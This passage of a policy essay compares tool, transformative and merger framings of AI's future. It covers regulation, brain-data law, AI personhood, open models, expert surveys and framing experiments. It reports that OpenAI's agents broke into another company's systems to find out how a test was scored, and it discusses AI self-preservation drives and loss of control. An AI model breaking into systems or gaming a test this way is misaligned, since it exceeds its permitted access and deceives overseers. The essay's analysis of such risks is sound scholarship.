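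Karpf (2026) makes a related complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though he wants regulation. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

The answer depends partly on which companies the rules would cover. Under the framework Anthropic published in June, the rules would cover a company only if it passed the same computing threshold and either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). Few start-ups would be covered. If the October bill leaves out the financial test, Sacks has a good point, but Congress could add the test back.

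In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has supported regulation even when this led people to accuse it of regulatory capture. That tells us little, because a company trying to capture its regulators would say the same. The AI Futures Project's position is more informative, because it doesn't sell AI models, yet it backs Amodei's testing rules and thinks his plan as a whole is too weak. The waiting period would also most hurt the company with the best model, which is arguably Anthropic at the moment. Amodei agrees with Karpf that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves, since a single defector could put the public at risk.

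But rules can protect large companies even if everyone who proposed them was sincere. Anthropic could easily afford a $10 million test that would ruin a small rival. The government could reduce this problem by paying for the tests, choosing the testers itself and leaving antitrust law in place.

The plan may not succeed anyway. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and want to regulate AI, but Stanton quotes a political scientist who expects the president to veto whatever they pass.

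### Brain data and legal persons

There is little policy yet for a future in which people merge with AI, and most of it concerns privacy. In November 2025 UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought and to require explicit consent. It also warns against using brain data to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against giving neurotechnology to children and young people except as treatment. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on national law.

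Some places have such laws. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information it yields. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-reading headsets, to delete a former senator's data. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information their privacy laws cover. California's definition excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, so headset data showing that a worker is tired count as neural, but the same conclusion drawn from her typing does not.

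The main worry with merger is that the machine part might make the decisions, and privacy laws would do little about that. A government that took this worry seriously might require makers to keep a record of what an implant contributed, test software updates as strictly as the original device, and set aside money for maintenance in case they go bankrupt.

The framings also bear on the dispute over legal personhood for AI. A legal person, such as a company, can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued instead that an AI with goals of its own would have less reason to fight people if it could own things and trade with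 them.

Pope Leo XIV opposes giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. He told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that doing so risks obscuring human responsibility (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026). He also insisted that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force stay under human oversight.

The Pope's objection is strong if AI is a tool. A hospital could assign its riskiest work to an AI "person" with no money, and injured patients would have nobody to sue who could pay them. Compulsory insurance would help compensate them, but the people who chose to use the AI would still escape blame. His objection is weaker against Salib and Goldstein, who worry about an AI that people can't fully control. But their proposal works only if the AI is weak enough to need trade, and owning property would help it become stronger.

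Utah lets an AI agent renew prescriptions, but since 2024 it has barred its government from treating AI as a legal person. Such a ban is simple enough to apply while people and machines are clearly distinct. If people merged with machines, it might take away a woman's property and vote when she uploaded her mind, but without a ban she could make ten copies of herself and claim ten votes.

### Spreading AI or containing it

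The framings conflict most directly over open-weight models. Suppose a developer releases one that is very good at finding security flaws. A hospital can use it to fix its systems, running it on its own computers so that patients' data never leaves them, but criminals can use the same model to attack any hospital that hasn't fixed its flaws. If the model later turns out to have dangerous aims, nobody can switch off all the copies.

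Legislators can repeal a licensing law, but a developer can't recall a published model, which seems to favour caution. Concentrated power can also be hard to reverse, though, because a company or government that had controlled the only powerful AI for ten years might be able to block the law's repeal.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands can make AI itself more powerful, by handing it decisions and private information that people would otherwise keep. Developers who don't trust users may let the AI decide which requests are safe, and give it access to a person's search history so that it can judge better.

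They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But building a superintelligence might also impose a grave risk on people who reasonably reject it, so a government that does nothing isn't neutral between them and the people who want to build it.

Governments can reduce the conflict by staggering access to models. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of a model with unusual hacking ability, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such programmes important but insufficient, because schools and small agencies need help too. Staggered access works well for flaws that people can fix in a few months, but it doesn't help with a model that is dangerous no matter who runs it.

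### What both camps accept

In their joint Asterisk essay, the two camps nevertheless agree on a fairly long list of policies:

- Fund research on alignment, but don't make alignment the only or last line of defence.
- Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and keep today's systems from autonomously controlling data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures and explain why they think their systems are safe.
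- Have independent auditors examine AI systems during training and at the end of it.
- Protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Build enough expertise in government to follow what the industry is doing.
- Help useful AI to spread through the economy, without forcing it in everywhere.
- Watch for rapid gains in capability that a company keeps secret.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the last item even though they doubt an intelligence explosion will happen, because secrecy would prevent oversight whether or not one does.

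Most of the list is about finding out what AI companies are doing, but the camps disagree about what governments should be able to do with that information. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough, and the blocking power and waiting period Amodei proposes go well beyond the list. The *AI 2027* team thinks it might one day make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once it has been rigorously proven safe.

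### Choosing without knowing which future is coming

Among the disputed policies, Narayanan and Kapoor would look for ones that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They reject estimating how likely each future is and picking the policy with the best average result. Car insurers can estimate risks from millions of past accidents, and poker players from the known contents of the deck, but nobody has a comparable record or model for advanced AI.

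The UK's Government Office for Science gives departments similar advice. It recommends asking of each scenario "what would it mean for my area?" and checking whether a policy would still achieve its aim. Departments can also use the scenarios to prepare contingency plans and choose early warning signs. For example, a health department might plan for Augmented Growth by keeping doctors practised at reading scans, then notice that in Take-Off the same doctors would be approving advice they couldn't understand. It could decide now what evidence would make it withdraw the software.

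Some made-up scores out of ten show how this differs from picking the policy with the best average. Here, a policy's regret is how far its score falls below that of the best available policy in the same future.

| Policy | Score if AI stays a tool | Score if AI becomes transformative | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the best models openly | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| License a few companies | 4 | 7 | 5 |
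| Test first, release later and fund defences | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The third policy isn't the best in either future, but it never does badly. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that AI would stay a tool would still choose open release, because its average score is 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the third policy. That choice is good only if the 90 per cent estimate is reliable.

A compromise can still do poorly in both futures. A weak licensing law, for example, might burden small companies and still let dangerous models through. The method also protects only against the futures people remember to include. The UK scenarios leave out merger and highly capable AI that spreads slowly, so a department should add them.

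*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, argues that humanity needs two things from any good policy: a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough security among competing powers to make that possible. Each depends on the other, since a government that fears an attack will hand decisions to AI if that lets it act faster. Fudan University's introduction to the paper stresses "optionality", or keeping choices open. This gives governments a reason to prefer reversible steps, but they would still have to judge whether published models or concentrated power would be harder to undo.

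Another RAND paper describes resilience as a hedge against several uncertainties at once, and suggests that it could also give a country a strategic advantage if AI incidents become common. A country that recovers quickly from attacks can risk using more AI.

The table rates the main policies by their probable effects if each framing were right. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments above, and people in every camp would dispute some of them.

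| Policy | Tool | Transformative | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better defences for hospitals, schools and power grids | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Independent testing before release | Helps if small firms can afford it | Helps | Helps if it covers implants |
| Open release of the best models | Helps | Harmful | Helps people depend less on one supplier |
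| Power to block training and releases | Harmful if it entrenches a few companies | Helps | Harmless |
| Caps on computing power | Harmful | Helps | Helps if they spare implants |
| A wait before new models do AI research | Harmless | Helps a little | Harmless |
| A verified US–China deal | Harmful if it expands state control of research | Helps if both sides keep to it | Helps by slowing separate AI |
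| Strict liability for autonomous, general systems | Harmless if narrower tools are exempt | Helps, but can't repair a catastrophe | Harmless |
| Protection of brain data | Harmless | Harmless | Helps |
| A ban on legal personhood for AI | Helps | Harmless | Harmful if it covers uploaded people |

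## What is wrong with sorting AI futures this way?

A government that uses these framings to choose its policies assumes that the future will fit one of the three. It may not, because each framing combines answers to several separate questions, and those answers don't have to go together.

### A tool for whom?

Suppose a landlord buys a program that screens tenants. She sets its standards, can overrule any decision and can cancel the contract, so for her it is a tool. A rejected applicant can't do any of those things. If every large landlord in the city buys the same program, it largely determines where he can live, and to him it looks much more like a force acting on society. The program could be fairly simple and have no goals of its own.

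The tool framing puts a dictatorship run with obedient AI in the same category as a democracy where everyone has an AI assistant, so a citizen who hears that AI will "remain a tool" doesn't know how much say she will have. A defender can reply that the framings concern whether people as a whole keep control, not whether each person does, but that is a fair answer only if the worry is about machines taking over.

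The framings also conflate what a system can do, how much it does without approval, and whether people can still choose to stop it.

| System | Better than people at its task? | Acts without approval? | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Yes | No | The driver |
| Utah's prescription agent | Not established | Yes | The state |
| Denning's customer service robot | No | Yes | The company, but not the caller |
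| Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, mid-2028 | Yes | Except on high-level decisions | In practice, nobody |

Someone who expects a transformative future could answer that the three go together in the long run, because as AI gets better, people let it act alone and eventually lose the ability to judge when to stop it. Gwern's argument gives good reasons to expect this. But it is a prediction, and the UK government's two middle scenarios, which have equally capable AI, show how it could fail. Building the prediction into the categories assumes that it will come true.

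### Stages, mixtures and destiny

The three futures could also follow one another or exist side by side. Licklider expected symbiosis to give way to full automation, and both camps in the Asterisk essay accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. The futures already overlap to some extent. In late 2026, AI does much of the discovery in some mathematical research, doctors still make most decisions in hospitals, and a few paralysed people speak through implants.

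This makes "Which framing is right?" a poor question. The framings are still useful, but they describe one activity at one time better than they describe the whole future. A student about to spend ten years training as a radiologist needs to know whether AI will still be a tool in radiology when she finishes. A government needs to know whether it could return to the tool stage after leaving it.

*WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025) draws on a distinction between "strong" narratives, which present AI as humanlike, superintelligent or a powerful transformative force, and "weak" ones, which describe particular applications. A health department would probably learn more from several weak narratives about its own clinics than from one strong narrative about humanity.

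Another complaint is that the framings treat the effects of technology as inevitable. "AI will stay a tool" and "AI will transform society" both sound like statements about machines, though the outcome also depends on what people do. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) object that people in the technology industry often reduce political questions to a battle between humans and machines. They point out that societies tempered earlier technologies with institutions such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. People had to fight for these institutions, often for a long time.

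The best-known works on each side mostly avoid technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own logic determines its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject it, and the future in *AI 2027* depends on a 6–4 committee vote. Kurzweil comes closer to it, because he derives his dates for humans merging with AI from a computing trend that he expects to continue whatever anyone decides.

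The complaint about ownership is harder to answer, because none of the three definitions specifies who owns the AI. A future in which every town's hospital runs its own models counts as a tool future, and so does one in which they all rent from a single company that can double the price. Growiec and colleagues study ownership closely, but they had to add it to the framings.

Farrell and colleagues also describe a conflict over ownership that the framings miss. Writers and publishers need each other, but each earns more when the other gets less. Large AI models worsen this old conflict because a few companies own systems that can process almost everything writers have published. A novelist could lose most of her income to these systems whether AI was a tool, a transformative force or something she had merged with.

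### AI as a cultural and social technology

Farrell and colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to see the models primarily as intelligent agents.

These older technologies produce "lossy" summaries, which leave out most of the detail and can't be used to recover it. A manufacturer who sees the price of copper rise can buy less without knowing about a strike in one country or a new railway in another. The price compresses all of this into one number. Government statistics similarly compress a population, and an election compresses millions of opinions into a choice of leaders.

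On this account, a language model does the same for written culture. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters shaped the model, and with the workers who rated its answers. The chatbot's conversational manner hides these people, much as a price tag hides the miners.

The comparison raises questions that the three framings don't. A model trained to be accurate on average will tend to do best on common cases and worst on rare ones. Patients with a rare disease might therefore get worse advice than other patients, even from a system that outscores doctors overall. AI might also make culture more uniform, as the sociologist Max Weber feared markets and bureaucracies would. Or culture might become more varied, if people had models with different perspectives argue with and correct one another.

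This resembles the tool framing, except that nobody sets the goals of a market as a whole the way a user decides what a tool is for. The market has no goals of its own either, yet market forces can close a town's only factory. So the answer to "Who decides, people or AI?" may be "neither". That answer fits gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any system rebelling, better than any of the three framings does.

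Farrell goes further in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He thinks the argument between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor is mostly about how fast AI will change things and whether it will have a dangerous agenda of its own. He quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who worries about how growing up with constant access to AI will affect children's personalities. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for such large social effects, but Farrell says that, as computer scientists, they have few specific arguments about what they will be. He admits that social scientists aren't ready to supply those arguments either.

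The weak point of the 2025 article is its account of what the models can do. Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models were "fundamentally different from intelligent agents" and that more data and computing power wouldn't change this, though they allowed that future systems might be more like agents. Since then, agents have worked on long projects with little human help, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems to find out how a test was scored. That break-in is hard to explain if models are like a library that people consult.

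AI can add to culture as well as summarise it. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses the cultural-technology view alongside work by Brinkmann and colleagues, who argue that AI creates new cultural traits. The standard example is a move that the program AlphaGo made in the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, which it had learned by playing against itself rather than by copying people.

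In the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still deny that large models are on their way to becoming agents with motives of their own. They think the real singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution and that AI is its latest stage. But their most useful claim, that AI could reorganise relations among people as markets do, doesn't depend on whether AI systems become agents. It could be true even if some of them also pursued their own goals, just as markets contain companies that pursue theirs.

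### Why detailed stories mislead

Scenarios are meant to help people think about the future, but their detail can distort judgements of how likely they are. The classic evidence is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman called Linda who had been a politically active philosophy student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. She cannot be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

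Some people may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. Neither group saw the other's question, and the second group gave higher estimates. The invasion gave a reason for the break, so the story was easier to believe even though the added event made it less probable.

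AI scenarios are full of such reasons. A story in which AI automates research may also include a Chinese theft, a leaked memo and a close vote in a committee. Each detail explains the next, so the story becomes more convincing as it grows, but each is also another thing that has to happen. If a story has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance and each independent of the others, the chance that all five happen is

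0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

So a reader could find every step likely and still have to conclude that the story will probably not happen.

Most steps in a real scenario aren't independent, however, and this can change the answer a great deal.

| How the steps are related | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|
| Ten independent steps at 80% | 11% |
| Five independent steps at 80% | 33% |
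| First step at 80%, each of the next four at 95% once the earlier ones have happened | 65% |
| First step at 80%, the next four certain to follow | 80% |

In *AI 2027*, AI that does all of a company's coding makes it more likely that AI will soon do most of the company's research. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps as if they were unrelated would make the scenario look less likely than it is. Growiec and Prettner avoid this mistake in their tree of dangers, which uses the probability of each event given that the earlier ones have happened.

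A sceptic can also misuse the arithmetic. In 2020 someone could have listed ten things that had to happen before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, given each an 80 per cent chance, and put the chance of all ten at 11 per cent. Splitting an event into more steps makes it look less likely unless the forecaster raises the probability of each step to match.

The general outcome may also be much more likely than any one story about it. If there are three independent routes to people losing control of AI, each with a 33 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 70 per cent. Showing that the details of *AI 2027* are improbable therefore does little to show that its kind of future is improbable. Likewise, the reassuring story Augmented Growth is less likely than "AI stays mostly a tool", because it also requires a shortage of computing power, safety standards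 agreed among allies and firms that choose not to cut many jobs.

Stories are useful because they make people think of things they would otherwise miss. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared the possible harms people named with and without stories. Without stories, 79 per cent of the answers fell into just three of 17 types: damage to health, loss of a service, and invasion of privacy. The researchers measured the spread of answers using entropy, which was 2.3 without a story, 2.9 with a story alone and 3.7 when participants also discussed the story interactively. These values are equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types. Some harms, such as political ones, came up only with interactive discussion.

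But people can think of more harms without judging them better. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which people used AI to write stories about how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. The stories made the risks feel closer, which is helpful if people had been ignoring a real danger but harmful if the danger was remote. According to the paper, extra detail can also make a story less credible when it doesn't fit the rest.

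A scholar interviewed in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) says that the "wonderful stories" in books by Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. To keep a good story from distorting their judgment of risk, planners can use stories to list possible outcomes, then estimate the probability of each outcome without the story's details before rereading the story.

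### Do experts really divide into camps?

The framings would be a poor guide to what experts think if they described only a few famous authors. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. They rated nine statements, taken from common objections in 42 interviews with AI experts, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

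The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. He calls this the "uncontrollable agent" view. He counted two beliefs as linked only if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

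These clusters match the tool and transformative framings only roughly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think safety is as simple as switching off a bad AI, so they propose several layers of control. Field didn't ask whether AI would do nearly all valuable work, which is the main economic claim of the transformative framing. None of the survey's nine statements concerned merging with AI, so it can't show whether a distinct group holds that view.

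The clusters are also clusters of beliefs, so the experts may not form two separate groups. Taller people tend to weigh more, but most people are near the middle in both height and weight. Most experts could likewise hold middling views even though the beliefs tend to go together. The average answer to the statement about tools was 3.06, almost exactly neutral, but we can't tell from the average whether the experts were undecided or split.

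The differences between professions depend heavily on the statement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

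Safety researchers disagreed strongly with other respondents about whether people could switch off AI, but hardly at all about whether AI would try to preserve itself. So even the belief that seems to define the "agent" camp doesn't separate the professions well. Safety researchers also made up only 9.3 per cent of respondents, and their averages are consistent with just seven people answering. If there were seven, the gap of 0.36 would have vanished if one of them had chosen "disagree" instead of "strongly agree".

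Field found that people who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the relationships were often weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different goals would seek similar means such as self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with thinking that risks were overstated. Squaring that figure shows one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

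He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It is equally possible that people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers. His experiment somewhat supports the second explanation. He gave each participant one of four short readings, three of which warned about technology, and their opinions barely changed. A short reading is a weak test, but it would probably have had some effect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism.

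Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the work. Some respondents fitted neither cluster. One wrote that the danger lay in "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", and another was more worried about unethical corporations than about evil AI. A better survey would ask about ownership and humans merging with AI, recruit far more people, and test statistically whether respondents fall into separate groups.

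### Does the wording change people's judgement?

Even a poor description can matter if it changes what people think. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, after a portrait made with AI sold for $432,500. The sellers had said that an artificial intelligence "managed to create art". The group that selected and printed the picture received the money, and a young programmer whose code they had apparently adapted got nothing.

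In the main experiment, about 320 people recruited online read about a similar picture. Half read that an artist had used AI as a tool, and half that the AI was itself an artist. The second group gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. Judging from the test statistics, these shifts were small to moderate, at about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) When participants divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people involved, the artist's share moved by about 0.6 standard deviations.

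A popular criticism of the agent framing is that talk of autonomous machines lets companies avoid blame, as Heidy Khlaaf thinks it does for OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. But an experiment by Epstein and colleagues found that such talk protected the person using the AI while increasing the responsibility of the person who built it. OpenAI was both user and builder in that incident, so the experiment can't settle whether Khlaaf is right. The experiment's two descriptions of the AI also differed both in what it did and in how humanlike it sounded, and either difference could have caused the effect.

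A later experiment with subtler wording had weaker results. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story in which "Dr. A.I." recommended a dangerous cure for a cold. In one version, the AI "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the AI generated the recommendation, and the company was more prominent. On a scale of 1 to 100, students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 50 in the first version and 49 in the second. They rated the company's at 72 and 69.

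Petersen and Almor found effects only after accounting for each student's experience with AI. Inexperienced students then blamed the AI more when the wording made it an agent. In the same kind of analysis, that wording reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company, the opposite of what Epstein and colleagues found for technologists. The sample was small, and the main effects only just passed the usual threshold for significance. Together, the experiments suggest that wording can shift blame, but not reliably or always in the same direction.

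Outside experiments, few people use the three framings to describe AI. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected 11,790 usable metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Only 10 per cent compared AI to a tool, another 10 per cent to a brain, 9 per cent to a search engine and 8 per cent to an assistant. Others compared it to a child, a genie, a god or a thief. No common metaphor was about merging with machines, though one person called AI "an external brain".

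The public's metaphors became 34 per cent more humanlike and 41 per cent warmer over the period, while the share calling AI a tool showed no clear trend. These changes matter if they affect behaviour. People's age, sex, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in how much they trusted it. Adding their metaphors, and how warm, competent and humanlike those were, raised this to 21 per cent. But Cheng and colleagues say their survey data can't show whether people trust AI because they see it as a friend or see it as a friend because they already trust it.

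The framings might also draw attention away from more urgent problems. Farrell and colleagues say that talk of superintelligent agents "actively distracts" from the real problems of today's AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a version of this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none.

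The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. But the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the larger third study.

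Hoes and Gilardi's findings are good evidence that people can worry about two things at once, at least just after reading a few headlines, but they don't show that institutions can. A research funder with a fixed budget has to take money from one project to pay for another, even if its staff are concerned about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for decisions about funding and regulation.

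*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the institutional version of the argument. People who make it have to show that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, and that this investment reduced action on present harms. But the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm. One could test the argument by checking whether research funders' and regulators' spending on present harms fell wherever their spending on catastrophic risks rose.

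### Whose interests does each story serve?

Distraction would be especially worrying if someone benefited from it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) studies AI stories as "sociotechnical imaginaries", Sheila Jasanoff's term for shared visions of a desirable future that institutions come to act on. It examines who wins and who loses in each story, and who has the power to change the outcome.

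The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, warns of extinction and wants an international "off switch" for AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen predicts abundance if governments leave entrepreneurs alone. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants communities that technology has harmed to help direct research and to be able to refuse a system altogether. The tool, transformative and merger framings all assume that somebody builds the AI, so refusal has no obvious place among them.

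According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, each story gives authority to different people. MIRI's favours experts and central coordination, Andreessen's favours company founders, and DAIR's favours local communities and activists. Oldenburg and Papyshev also think each story presents the future as fixed unless everyone adopts its remedy, which makes other policies look pointless. They would rather have governments run small trials, record what AI does to people and adjust the rules as they learn.

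The charge of determinism is too broad. Someone who warns that "the bridge will collapse unless we repair it" believes that people can still choose to repair it. Oldenburg and Papyshev's alternative also works badly for a disaster that nobody can learn from afterwards. They reply that nuclear regulators learned from accidents and near misses, and that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. But they leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds.

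Each of the three framings can serve the interests of the people who promote it. Companies that sell AI to hospitals benefit if regulators see it as an ordinary tool, and so do doctors who want to stay in charge of it. A developer raising billions of dollars benefits if investors expect it to transform the economy. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both promoted merging with AI and founded companies that make brain interfaces.

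None of this shows that a framing is false. Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't sell AI models, but an organisation that warns about AI gains attention and donations when people are frightened. Everyone in the debate has some stake in it, so the question is most useful for deciding whose evidence needs an independent check.

Oldenburg and Papyshev can't show that the stories shape policy, because they studied one text per group and didn't trace how its ideas reached officials. They suggest interviewing the people involved, but officials may not remember where an idea came from, or may not want to say that it came from a lobbyist. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act. A researcher could supplement the interviews by checking which groups' wording and proposals later appeared in the law.

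Another test would compare what the same company says to different audiences. If interests drive the choice of framing, a developer should describe its product as an autonomous agent to investors, and as a tool under the customer's control when an injured customer sues. Using the same description in its advertising, securities filings and court defence would count against the theory. Researchers could also give officials identical facts about an incident, randomly described as either a tool's failure or an agent's decision, and ask them to divide a fixed budget between product safety, alignment research and help for the victims. Because the budget is fixed, this would also test whether attention to one danger takes money from another.
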